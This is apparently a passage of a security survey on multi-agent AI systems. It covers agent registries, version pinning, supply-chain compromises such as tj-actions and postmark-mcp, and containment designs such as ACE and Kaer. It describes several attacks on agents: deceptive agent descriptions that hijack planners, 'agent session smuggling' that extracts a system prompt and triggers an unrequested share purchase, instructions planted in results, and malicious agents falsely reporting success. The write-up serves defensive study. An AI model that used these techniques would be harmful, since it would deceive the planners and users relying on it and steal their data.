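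GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* calls registered agents trustworthy because they have passed domain validation, received certificates and been recorded in the log. It also promises to end uncertainty about what an agent "actually does". Courtney and colleagues are more careful, saying that the authority in their design establishes who an agent is but doesn't judge its behavior. MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS* describes a business platform that uses the same proof of domain ownership to mark agents as "trusted and verified". A customer could easily take this label to mean someone had tested the agent.

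### AGNTCY and commercial marketplaces

AGNTCY is open-source software for finding, identifying and connecting agents from different companies. Cisco released it in March 2025. The Linux Foundation (2025) took over the project that July, with Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat among its first members. The AGNTCY directory identifies each record by a digest of its contents, so an altered record gets a new identifier. This reveals changes to the record, but not to the code of the agent it describes. The directory is spread over many servers, so removing a bad record from one does not necessarily remove the copies on others.

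According to *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, the commercial marketplaces run by Google Cloud and AWS review an agent's implementation and compliance before publishing it, but neither has a rule against descriptions that claim broad coverage or high reliability. An attacker with a working hotel agent could therefore pass the review with an exaggerated description that wins it bookings. The marketplace would probably know who its sellers were, which makes fraud riskier for the sellers.

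A review can also go out of date quickly. Of the servers in Kraishan's study that changed, at least half first changed on the day they were published. Those changes were to the servers' entries, which a marketplace could review again, but it could not do the same for code on a seller's own server. Removing a listing would stop new customers from finding the agent, but the seller's server would keep running, so existing customers would need a separate warning.

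### Does admission come before every other defense?

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* argues for strict admission by following a task from start to finish. A network must decide which agents to admit before it can give them permissions, pass information between them, combine their judgments and settle payment. An agent admitted under false pretenses appears in searches, receives tasks and builds a reputation, so the mistake affects every later stage. The survey concludes that monitoring during execution cannot fully repair a network that has admitted an illegitimate agent.

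The experiments on agent confusion support this. ToolHijacker's descriptions and the altered description of the database agent took effect before any agent had started work. That is too early for a monitor to catch them, but a registry could block them by rejecting the entries.

The argument is much weaker for hijacking, because a registry can be right to admit an honest payment agent that an attacker then replaces. The survey accepts that a properly admitted agent can misbehave later, and it calls for checks throughout an agent's life. Its conclusion also depends on the word "fully", because monitoring can't undo a bad admission but might stop a payment agent after the first stolen card number, before it steals many more.

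The survey recommends that registries rely on current, independent evidence of an agent's abilities instead of the agent's own description. Researchers can often tell from a service's answers which model it runs on, which could expose an agent that advertises an expensive model but uses a cheap one. Trials on realistic tasks are harder to arrange. In one benchmark that the survey cites, no model exceeded 15% accuracy on tasks with several steps and vague instructions. Newer models may do better, but a good score on simple requests doesn't guarantee a good score on difficult ones.

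### Rankings and reputation

Some registries rank agents by popularity or customer ratings. These signals are more useful than an agent's description because they come from outside the provider, but an attacker can fake them. According to the survey, anyone who can easily create many identities can use them to distort ratings, recommendations and the apparent demand for a service.

Suppose 40 real customers have given a fraudulent hotel agent an average of 2 stars out of 5. If the attacker adds n false ratings of 5 stars, the average becomes

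(40 × 2 + 5n) / (40 + n)

The attacker needs 200 false ratings to raise the score to 4.5. That might be expensive if each rating required a paid booking, but easy if it required only a free account. Requiring proof of domain ownership gives limited protection, because the owner of one domain can create any number of addresses under it. A rating service would have to count all of these as a single customer.

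Genuine popularity is a weak guide too. Stacklok's *Registry criteria*, the rules of a curated list of MCP servers, combines manual review with minimum numbers of GitHub stars and maintainers. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses and found almost no correlation between stars and the number of findings. The most popular tenth did have the lowest rate of serious findings, at 7.5%, compared with 11.1% overall. But the scanner produced many false alarms and looked mainly for careless programming, so its results can't show whether popular servers are less likely to be malicious.

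An agent's good reputation may even help a hijacker. ANS lets rating services attach an agent's history to its domain, so that an honest provider keeps its reputation after each update. An attacker who takes over the domain inherits that reputation until someone detects the change of control.

### One operator or many?

The blockchain survey argues that agents from different companies need shared records that no single company controls. A blockchain keeps copies of its records on many machines, and their owners have to agree on each addition, so one dishonest operator can't quietly rewrite an agent's history or give its name to someone else. The survey describes blockchains as an aid to other defenses, since they can't establish whether an agent's output is true or a tool is safe. At one point, however, it also calls them a necessity for open networks of agents.

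A blockchain preserves the record of a version well, but so does a public log of the kind ANS uses. A blockchain can show which key first claimed the name "Postmark", but not whether that key belongs to the company, so someone outside the system still has to settle any dispute over the name. It adds only proof that a review took place, and storing a false claim about hotel coverage on thousands of machines doesn't make the claim true.

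A central operator can settle disputes and remove malicious agents quickly, but a break-in there can affect every user, as the flaw at Smithery showed. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in ANS. If one company runs both the registration authority and the log, an attacker who controls its systems could forge entries without any independent check. They propose letting different companies run the two and regularly publishing a digest of the log on a separate distributed ledger, which avoids putting the whole registry on a blockchain.

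Having many registries creates risks of its own. PolicyLayer's *MCP Registry OIDC Token Replay* describes a flaw in the MCP Registry's software before version 1.7.6. The tokens that publishers used to log in through GitHub's automated system were not tied to one registry, so a malicious registry could reuse a token to publish on another registry under that publisher's name. PolicyLayer, which sells security controls for MCP, assumes that the official registry has installed the fix. The attack required several registries that accepted the same tokens, so more operators would have given an attacker more opportunities.

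Providers can also publish their agents directly in DNS, without a registry, through DNS-AID, a project the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in May. An attacker then has no central list to break into, but there is also no registry operator to remove a malicious hotel agent.

### Private lists of approved agents

A company can avoid many of these problems by keeping its own registry. The official MCP Registry doesn't accept servers that only a limited group can reach and recommends private registries for them. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* describes how an organization can run a private registry to control which servers its AI tools may use. The organization can copy entries from the public registry and add its own information, such as the date and result of a security scan. ANS also allows internal registries and registries that business partners share.

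| | Public registry | Private list |
|---|---|---|
| who can add an agent | anyone who meets the registry's conditions | the company's own staff |
| what an attacker needs for agent confusion | an entry and a persuasive description | approval from the staff |
| effect of a hijacked agent | can reach all its users | the same for this company, if the agent is on its list |
| withdrawal | depends on the operator, search services and users' software | the company can block the agent in its own planner |
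| choice of agents | wide, and available during a task | only those approved in advance |

The private list is a much better defense against agent confusion, because a stranger's description never reaches the planner. Before approving an agent, an employee can check the provider's domain against a contract or an invoice, which a planner probably can't do in the middle of a booking. Staff can still approve a bad agent, as developers did when they recommended postmark-mcp to their colleagues.

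Restricting the planner to approved agents prevents the open discovery that A2A was designed to allow. If a customer wants a hotel in a town that none of the approved agents covers, the planner has to abandon the task or wait for someone to review another agent. A company could relax the rule for tasks that involve no private data, such as looking up the weather. But the weather agent's description would still enter the planner's context and might distort the rest of the plan, so the company would need to filter the description or use a separate planner.

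A private list also makes it simpler to remove an agent, because the company controls both the list and the planner that reads it. Staff can remove a hijacked payment agent before the next booking, but only if they have learned of the hijacking by then.

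## What does fixing an agent's version prevent?

Version pinning can protect a company from a hijacking that nobody has noticed yet. The company keeps using the version it approved, so it doesn't automatically receive an attacker's new release. How well this works depends on what the company pins.

### Three kinds of pin

Suppose the payment agent is a package that the travel company installs on its own machines. The company's configuration could identify the package in three ways:

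- A movable label, such as "latest", refers to whichever release the publisher currently attaches it to.
- A version number, such as 2.4.1, should always refer to the same release, but only the repository can enforce this. The package repository npm refuses a second upload under a number that a publisher has already used. Other repositories are less strict.
- A digest depends on the package's contents, so an attacker can't attach it to different contents without finding two sets of files with the same digest.

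A version number on GitHub may only be a label. GitHub identifies each saved state of a project, called a commit, by a digest known as its hash. Publishers mark some commits with tags such as "v44". *CVE-2023-49291 and More* (2024) explains that anyone with write access to a project can move a tag to a different commit. According to CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer*, moving a tag doesn't change the release page, the tag's name or the publication dates.

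### The tj-actions attack

In March 2025 an attacker used this technique on tj-actions/changed-files, a component that lists the files affected by a change to a project. Programmers build such components, called GitHub Actions, into automated jobs. More than 23,000 projects used this one, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker obtained an access token belonging to a bot that could change the project.
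2. The attacker moved the project's existing tags to a single malicious commit.
3. Automated jobs that referred to one of those tags fetched the malicious code the next time they ran.
4. The code searched the machine's memory for passwords and keys and printed them in the job's log. If the project was public, anyone could read them.

A job that had used "v44" for months therefore received new code, even though nobody had changed its configuration. The security company Wiz reports in *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* (2025) that users who had pinned a commit hash were safe unless they had updated to the malicious hash during the attack.

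NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is consistent with this. It reports that the attacker pointed the tags v1 through v45.0.7 at one malicious commit on March 14 and 15. It doesn't mention users who had pinned a hash, but moving a tag doesn't change the older commits.

In March 2026, an attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags on a GitHub Action for Trivy, a security scanner. The maintainers' advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026) reproduces, lists users as unaffected if they had pinned a safe commit hash. The 77th tag also stayed safe because the maintainers had published it using a GitHub feature that locks a release. A version number can be as reliable as a digest if the host prevents changes, but the user then has to trust the host.

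Even a digest covers only the files it was computed from. Shortly before the tj-actions attack, someone moved a tag on another GitHub Action, reviewdog/action-setup. Five other reviewdog actions fetched it by that tag, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-30154* warns that they were compromised "regardless of version or pinning method". In the Trivy attack, too, users who had pinned the scanner's action to a commit from before April 9, 2025 got a safe copy of the action, but that copy could still fetch a malicious installer. To prevent this, a pin has to cover everything a component downloads, which is the purpose of a lock file (a list of the exact version and digest of every package in a project).

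### What can be pinned in an agent?

| Component | What the user can pin | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| installed package | all its files and the packages it depends on | outside services, including the language model |
| skill | its instructions and scripts | web pages that it tells the agent to read |
| remote MCP server | its tools' names, descriptions and input formats | the server's code and data |
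| remote A2A agent | its card | its code, model, prompts and tools |

If the travel company runs the payment agent locally, it can pin the whole agent. If another company runs the agent, the planner can store a digest of the agent's card and stop when the card changes, but this would not detect new code at the same address if the card stayed the same.

Accepting only one version number doesn't help, because the publisher can write anything in the card's version field. A provider could offer each version at its own address and promise never to change it, but the caller couldn't check that promise without the kind of hardware report described earlier.

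A tool's behavior can change even when the user has pinned its version. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test requests to 59 tools from 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their pinned versions had not changed. Three did so after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, perhaps because the installer had fetched newer dependencies. The study doesn't suggest that any of these changes was an attack.

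### How does pinning a tool's description work?

An MCP user can at least pin the text that the model reads. Since the official registry leaves out tools' descriptions, users have to make their own record. PyPI's *mcpseal*, the page for a small open-source program, describes one way to do this:

1. The program starts every MCP server that the user has configured and computes a digest of each tool's name, description and input format.
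2. It saves the digests in a lock file, which programmers can share with the rest of their project.
3. It changes the application's settings so that all traffic to the servers passes through the program.
4. If a tool's description or input format later produces a different digest, the program blocks the tool.

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner with a similar feature. Either program should detect the attack in the company's WhatsApp demonstration, in which a harmless tool's description became malicious at the second launch.

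Pinning a digest of a tool's description doesn't catch changes that leave the description the same. The malicious version of postmark-mcp differed from the previous version by one line of code, so its tool descriptions presumably had the same digests. Pinning also doesn't show whether the first description was honest.

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, would cover a little more. The provider could add to the definition a digest of the tool's API contract, which is a formal description of the requests the provider's server accepts and the answers it returns. A change to the contract would then require the user's approval. But a payment tool could start secretly copying card numbers without changing its contract, and a dishonest provider could change the contract and leave the old digest in place.

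Users would also get many alarms about harmless changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. A digest can't distinguish a spelling correction from a new malicious instruction, so somebody has to read each change.

### Who would have received the malicious postmark-mcp?

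The publisher of postmark-mcp released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on September 17, 2025, and Koi's report followed eight days later. What a user received depended on how they had installed the package:

| Period | User pinned to an earlier version | User with automatic updates | New user |
|---|---|---|---|
| before September 17 | a working version | a working version | a working version |
| from September 17 until the package's deletion | the same working version | version 1.0.16 at the next update | version 1.0.16, unless they asked for an older one |
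| after the deletion | the installed copy still works, but npm can't supply another | version 1.0.16, until they uninstall it | nothing |

Fixing the agent's version number would have been enough here, because the attacker published a new release and left the old ones alone. A digest would have added protection only if someone had altered an earlier version.

Pinning could also have kept the malicious version in place. Someone who first installed the package on September 20 and recorded its digest would have pinned version 1.0.16. Every later check would have confirmed that the package was unchanged, and the package would have continued copying email.

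### How should a pinned system update?

Pinning an agent's version keeps out security fixes as well as malicious updates. A programmer who had pinned Cursor to a version before 1.3, for example, would still have the flaw that let an attacker replace an approved command. Pinned versions can also stop working. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of working remote MCP servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over three months, mostly because of failures that the paper attributes to incompatible changes.

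Someone therefore has to update the pinned versions. Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* recommends a program that replaces GitHub tags with commit hashes and can later update those hashes. But running the program automatically as soon as a new version appears brings back most of the original risk. Wiz's exception for users who updated during the tj-actions attack applies to this case.

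**Waiting before installing an update** gives other people time to discover an attack. Cline replaced its malicious release after about eight hours, and the malicious Trivy components were available for between three and twelve hours. A one-day delay would have been enough in both cases, but postmark-mcp would have required more than eight days. Waiting works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. It also leaves known flaws open for longer, so a company needs a faster route for urgent fixes. Waiting would not have helped users of the tj-actions tags, because a rule based on a release's age would have accepted a tag several years old.

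**Reviewing the changes** between two versions can reveal an attack before anyone runs the code. The edits to postmark-mcp and Cline were both short. A reviewer has to compare the published packages rather than the public source code. In the Trivy attack, for instance, the malicious code never entered the project's main branch.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that reviewing only the servers that have changed frequently leaves too many others unchecked. It recommends tying each approval to the exact contents reviewed and also re-examining every server at regular intervals.

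**A staged release** sends a small share of the work to the new version first. The travel company might run a new payment agent on invented card numbers for a week, then on one booking in a hundred. This would reveal failed payments quickly. It would reveal secret copying only if someone watched where the agent sent data. The security company StepSecurity discovered the tj-actions attack this way, when its software detected a connection to an unexpected web address.

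**Repeat testing** compares an agent's current answers with earlier ones. In Chen and colleagues' method, a tester stores a tool's responses to a bank of requests while the tool is still trusted. Later the tester sends a secret random selection of m requests and computes the average difference:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m) / m

Each d measures how much one new response differs from the stored one, on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring details such as timestamps. If D exceeds a set limit, the tester rejects the tool.

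The number of requests matters because an attacker may change only a few answers. If a replaced hotel agent answers a share p of requests differently, the chance that none of m random requests reveals the change is roughly (1 − p)^m. With 32 requests, this is about 3% if the agent changes one answer in ten, but 19% if it changes one in twenty.

Chen and colleagues tested a version in which each d is 0 if the two responses match exactly and 1 if they don't. The limit on D was above zero, so a tool could give a few different answers and still pass. For eight tools whose changes the stored requests could reveal, replacements passed 0.6% of checks with 32 requests and none with 64. For two others, no stored request revealed the change, so the replacement always passed. The test never rejected an unchanged tool, but tools whose answers legitimately vary between calls, such as those that return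 live hotel prices, would be harder to judge.

The four practices also differ in whether they would have caught postmark-mcp and whether they work for remote agents:

| Practice | Would it have caught postmark-mcp 1.0.16? | Can a caller use it for a remote agent? |
|---|---|---|
| waiting period | yes, if it lasted more than eight days | no, the provider's change takes effect at once |
| review of differences | yes, if the reviewer noticed the added line | only for the card |
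| staged release | only if someone checked the outgoing emails | only if the provider keeps both versions running |
| repeat testing | no, if it compared only the tool's answers | yes, for changes that affect the answers |

So repeat testing is the only one of these methods a caller can use without the provider's help, but it would miss a payment agent that steals card numbers while otherwise working normally.

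### Preventing a return to an old version

An attacker may prefer an old release with a known flaw to a new one. Suppose version 2.4.2 of the payment agent fixes a flaw in version 2.4.1. An attacker who controls a download server could keep offering version 2.4.1, and its signature would still be valid because the publisher signed it.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software update systems, prevents this with signed lists that have version numbers and expiry dates of their own. A client checks for an update as follows:

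1. It downloads a small timestamp file, which typically expires within days or even hours. This file identifies the current snapshot.
2. It downloads the snapshot, which gives the current version number of every list of files in the repository.
3. It downloads the list it needs, which contains the size and digest of each available file.
4. It downloads the agent and compares its digest with the one in the list.

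The client checks the signature at each of the first three steps. It also remembers the highest version number v_last that it has accepted for each file, and accepts a file with version number v and expiry date t_exp only if

v ≥ v_last and the current time is before t_exp

If the attacker sends last month's list, the list's version number is too low. If the attacker blocks all new lists and keeps sending the most recent one the client has seen, the timestamp soon expires and the client reports a problem. The expiry date also protects a new client, which has no earlier version number to compare against.

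These numbers belong to the lists rather than the agent, so a publisher can withdraw version 2.4.1 of the agent by removing it from the next list, or keep it listed for customers who still need it. The publisher can keep the keys for the lists of files offline so someone who breaks into the download server can't add a malicious release.

The same rules would stop a dishonest host from serving an old agent card with its original signature. TUF would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the publisher would have held the signing keys. TUF also cannot control which version a remote provider runs.

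### Listing an agent's components

After an attack, a company has to find out which of its systems used the compromised component. In its advisory on tj-actions, OSV told users to review every job that ran on March 14 or 15. Finding the affected systems is much easier if the company already has a software bill of materials, which lists the packages in each program and their versions.

An agent's behavior also depends on things that aren't packages. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes an agent bill of materials that covers them:

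| Component | What the list records | A change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| model | name, provider and version; a digest of its weights; the source of any fine-tuning data; how the developers aligned it | a switch to a different model |
| prompts and memory | digests of the system prompt and the initial memory; the prompt's source | an added instruction to prefer certain hotels |
| tools and MCP servers | name, version, digest and permissions; a signature; the date of the last security review | a tool that can now send data elsewhere |
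| packages | name, version, license and known vulnerabilities | a compromised release |

The required items are the model's name and version, the prompt's digest and source, and the names and versions of tools and packages. The digest of the model's weights is optional, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers the weights of their closed models. For closed models, Chu suggests a certificate in which the provider ties a model's name to a particular version of its service, though the customer would still have to trust the provider.

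The proposal is at an early stage. Chu announces a machine-readable format and a program that checks lists against it in the abstract, but calls the list a conceptual specification in the survey and leaves automatic generation for later work. Koi detected the postmark-mcp attack from the package's behavior, so Chu goes too far in claiming that attacks like it are "structurally undetectable" without such a list. A list with digests would have shown that the package had changed, but someone would still have had to find out why.

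The list also needs to include past versions to be useful after an attack. If the travel company knows only the current versions, it can't tell whether its payment agent used a compromised tool last month. Chu's fields don't include the web pages that a skill tells an agent to read, so they would not have shown the change in AIR's experiment. A remote provider would have to supply its own list, which the caller can't compare with the running agent.

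Pinning an agent's version or listing its components doesn't help if the agent was malicious when the company first chose it. If the planner picks an attacker's hotel agent because of a false description, pinning that agent only ensures that the company gets the same malicious version every time. Automatic updates wouldn't help either, because the attacker also writes the updates.

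## What limits the damage once a malicious agent is in the plan?

Once a malicious hotel agent has received a task, it can harm the user by keeping a copy of the data, returning false results, or planting instructions in its replies for the planner or another agent to follow. Screening its description no longer helps at that point, but limiting what the agent learns and how far its replies affect the rest of the system still can.

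### Instructions hidden in a conversation

Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated an attack that uses planted instructions, which it calls agent session smuggling. An A2A task can involve several messages, since a remote agent may need to ask for details before it answers. A malicious agent can use the extra messages to ask for things the task doesn't require.

In the demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request to a malicious research agent. The research agent asked harmless-looking questions until the assistant had revealed the user's earlier chats, its own instructions and its list of tools. In a second run, the research agent got the assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. It also delivered the news, which is all the user would have seen in an ordinary chat window.

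Unit 42 hasn't seen the attack in real use and gives no success rate. It thinks the best defense is to have a person approve every sensitive action through a channel the LLM can't influence, such as a push notification. That would have stopped the share purchase but probably not the leak, because answering a colleague's question doesn't look like a sensitive action.

### ACE: planning without reading descriptions

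Descriptions can't mislead a planner that never reads them. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, built a system on this principle. They designed it for apps, which an LLM finds through their descriptions and calls like tools, but worker agents could take the apps' place. ACE handles a request in three stages:

1. **Abstract plan.** An LLM reads only the user's request and, if the operator supplies one, a trusted note about the system's general abilities. It invents the components it would like to have, such as one that finds hotel rooms, and writes a short program that uses them.
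2. **Matching.** A search program finds installed apps whose descriptions resemble each invented component. An LLM then considers each app separately and decides whether it could do the job. Finally, an ordinary program checks where the plan would send private data.
3. **Execution.** Each app runs in its own isolated environment and receives only the data for its step. Its output must have the type that the plan expects, such as a number, and no LLM reads the output to decide what happens next.

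A hotel agent's description can therefore affect only its own place in the plan, and can't add steps or get a rival excluded. But a malicious hotel agent that fits the role can still pass the matching stage. If several apps fit, ACE prefers the one that needs fewer permissions, and an earlier version of *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) broke ties at random. Against four equally suitable rivals, the attacker would then win one booking in five, far fewer than ToolHijacker's descriptions won. The attacker could improve these odds by installing several copies or by declaring fewer permissions than the honest agents.

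To protect private data, ACE gives each piece of data a set of labels, such as "travel" or "financial", and each app a clearance. An app may receive data only if

labels of the data ⊆ clearance of the app

which means that the clearance has to include every label. Data computed from several sources carries all their labels. In the paper's example, ACE refuses to run a plan that would send bank details through an email app cleared only for personal data.

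Suppose the hotel agent has clearance for travel data, and the payment agent has clearance for both travel and financial data. The hotel agent can receive the dates, but ACE would reject any plan that sent it the card number. This works only if the card number comes from a separate store. If the user typed it into the request and labelled the request as financial, everything in the plan would carry that label, and the hotel agent couldn't receive the dates either. ACE also labels an app's output with the app's full clearance, so the hotel agent couldn't receive a receipt from the payment agent. If the user mislabels data, ACE's check won't detect a resulting leak.

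Li and colleagues used two benchmarks to test whether instructions in one app's output could make ACE call an attacker's app. This never happened in the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent. In 2,000 trials on Agent Security Bench, ACE called an attacker's app three times, each time because the app suited the user's task. The researchers don't count these calls as security failures, which is fair in a test of prompt injection, but a malicious agent that suits the task is the main danger in agent confusion.

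ACE ran the right app in 85% of the InjecAgent cases with its best combination of models, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5. On three sets of tool-use tasks from LangChain, it got 80 to 100% of the results right with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Each request cost 1 to 55 cents and took 11 to 21 seconds. The main results don't include the same models without ACE, so they don't show how many fewer tasks the models complete with the protection.

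Some failures come from the design itself. The earlier version of the paper describes a user who asked ACE to find "my future flight". The planner couldn't see the installed apps, so it invented one that searched for flights by origin, destination and date. The user's real app looked up existing reservations, so the matching stage rejected it and the task failed. The later version added the trusted note to prevent such misunderstandings.

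### Kaer: checking every change of plan

ACE settles its plan before any agent starts work, so it handles unplanned events badly. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same university, lets the planner revise the plan but checks each revision against fixed rules.

The user first lists the capabilities that the task may use, such as searching for rooms or making payments. A registry records which capabilities each agent offers and which other agents may receive its output. An ordinary program accepts a plan only if every subtask meets these conditions, among others:

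- The agent offers all the capabilities that the plan gives it.
- The user has allowed those capabilities.
- If the agent receives another agent's output, the registry permits this.

An agent's calls to tools and models pass through a gateway that blocks any capability outside the current subtask. If the agent fails, it chooses from a fixed list of reasons, such as a missing input or a refused request. The planner receives only that choice, not an explanation in the agent's own words. The planner then repairs the plan with seven permitted operations, such as adding a subtask or giving one to a different agent, and the program checks the result.

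In the travel example, the registry would allow only the payment agent to receive output from the agent that stores card numbers. A malicious hotel agent could keep reporting a missing input, and the planner might respond by sending it other agents' results. Mallick and colleagues accept that an attacker could collect data this way, but only data that the registry lets the agent have, which would exclude the card number. However, the rules don't cover the instructions that the planner writes for each agent, so the user still shouldn't type the card number into the request.

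Kaer treats the registry as trusted, which is a demanding assumption. If an attacker registered the hotel agent as a payment agent too, the planner could assign it the payment, because the user has allowed payments for the trip as a whole. The registries described earlier mostly confirm who owns a name, so a company using Kaer would have to check each agent's listed capabilities itself.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during the work, such as a broken document reader. They ran each task five times without an attack, then made the file-handling agent malicious, gave it 14 different aims, and ran 820 trials with each model. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, a multi-agent system without special defenses, and ControlValve, an earlier defense that limits which agents may run and in what order. In each cell, the first figure is the share of tasks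 completed without an attack, and the second is the share of attacks that failed.

| Model | Kaer | ControlValve | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.3% / 92.3% | 54.3% / 69.8% | 91.4% / 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.7% / 88.0% | 34.3% / 80.4% | 78.6% / 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.4% / 79.9% | 54.3% / 78.7% | 84.3% / 50.1% |

Kaer stopped the most attacks with every model, although its lead over ControlValve with DeepSeek was tiny. It also completed fewer tasks than Magentic-One, by 13 percentage points with Terra, 27 with Sol and 43 with DeepSeek. With either GPT-5.6 model, it could solve the same eight tasks but rarely completed the other six. Most of those six required a detail, such as where to find some data, that the failing agent could not tell the planner. When the researchers let agents explain their failures freely, Kaer completed 74.3% of tasks with Sol but stopped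 only 75.7% of attacks.

Many of the attacks that still worked bypassed the planner. A malicious agent could report success and put instructions in its result, which the next agent sometimes followed. It could also do no work and report that it had finished. With Sol, this succeeded in 34% of trials against Kaer but never against Magentic-One, whose planner reads every reply. Mallick and colleagues therefore added an LLM that checks each result. In trials where the malicious agent always reported success, this check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT-5.6 models.

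### Giving each agent only what it needs

ACE and Kaer both apply the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access that its job requires. A company can also apply this principle to an ordinary planner. For the trip to San Francisco, it might set these limits:

| Agent | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| flight | passengers' names, airports, dates | card number, hotel |
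| hotel | city, dates, guests' names | card number, flights |
| payment | card number, amount, payee | the rest of the itinerary |

The payment agent would pay the hotel and send the hotel agent only a confirmation.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which such limits can apply, including the tools an agent can see, the contents of each call, the data that comes back and the authority that an agent passes on. For instance, if the hotel agent delegates the room search to a second agent, the second agent should get only the authority the search requires. The paper also warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for more access than the user intended. A malicious hotel agent could claim to need the card number to hold a room. An LLM that decides what each agent needs might accept this claim, so a fixed rule is safer.

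Companies rarely set such tight limits. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not its current task requires it. Excess permissions are also common in ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub had more permissions than they needed.

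Limits can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *GapLeak* (2026) tested agents that use websites, with three frameworks and six models. Telling the agents to use only necessary data reduced unauthorized disclosure somewhat, but they completed fewer tasks. A check at submission removed most of the disclosure without lowering the success rate further. The study doesn't cover planners that send data to other agents, but a planner could run a similar check on each outgoing message.

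### Systems without a planner

These defenses need a planner, or a program running alongside it, to enforce them. Some systems have neither. Each agent does what it can of the task and passes the rest to another agent it chooses, so nobody sees a complete plan.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, tested such a system with four agents, one of them malicious. The tasks required the agents to combine facts that no single agent had. The researchers ran 20 tasks five times each for every attack, using GPT-6.1 Sol and a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the task reached the malicious agent in 63 to 74% of runs. When it did, the agent could:

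- make every task fail that the system would otherwise have solved, by giving a false answer or rewriting the task;
- spoil 46% of them by corrupting only an intermediate result;
- multiply the number of input tokens by 7.7 by padding the task with extra text;
- extract 94% of another agent's relevant memories of earlier tasks, measured by the overlap in wording.

In a travel system, those memories could include other customers' trips.

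As a defense, Laws and colleagues have each agent sign its message and include a digest of the message before it:

m_i = (task, sender, receiver, result, remaining work, h(m_{i−1}))

The full message also includes a deadline and a list of permitted agents, among other fields. An agent that altered an earlier message would break the chain, and the next agent could detect this before starting work. The signatures add almost no running time. They exposed four of the thirteen attacks while the task was still running.

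The other nine attacks broke no rule of the protocol, so an LLM read the record afterwards and named one agent as responsible. Averaged over all thirteen attacks, the defense identified the malicious agent in 98% of cases, although for the four that broke the chain it could only narrow the blame to two agents. Because the LLM was told in advance that an attack had taken place, the result doesn't show how often it would blame an honest agent after a task with no attack.

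This defense also conflicts with least privilege. Each agent passes on the whole record, including the user's original request, so a card number in that request would reach every agent along the way. An audit could help the company identify the thief, but it couldn't undo the theft.

### Misused data and bad work

An agent can also misuse data it needs for its task. A false hotel agent that receives only a guest's name and dates can still tell when that guest will be away from home. A hijacked payment agent receives the card number because it can't pay without it. The company could reduce the possible loss by using a card number that works for only one payment of a fixed amount. An attacker who runs both the flight agent and the hotel agent can combine the data they receive, even if each gets only the minimum.

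Bad work is hard to detect automatically. In one of ACE's tests, a malicious ride app returned a paragraph of instructions instead of a fare. ACE reported an error for that app, because it expected a number, and still showed the honest app's fare. A false but plausible fare would have passed this check. Mallick and colleagues exclude the correctness of results from Kaer's guarantees, because open-ended tasks often have no known right answer to compare with.

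For a hotel booking, the planner could ask a second agent for the price of the same room, or the user could check the hotel's own website before paying. Either check could expose an inflated price, but neither would expose an agent that books the right room and also sells the guest's travel dates.
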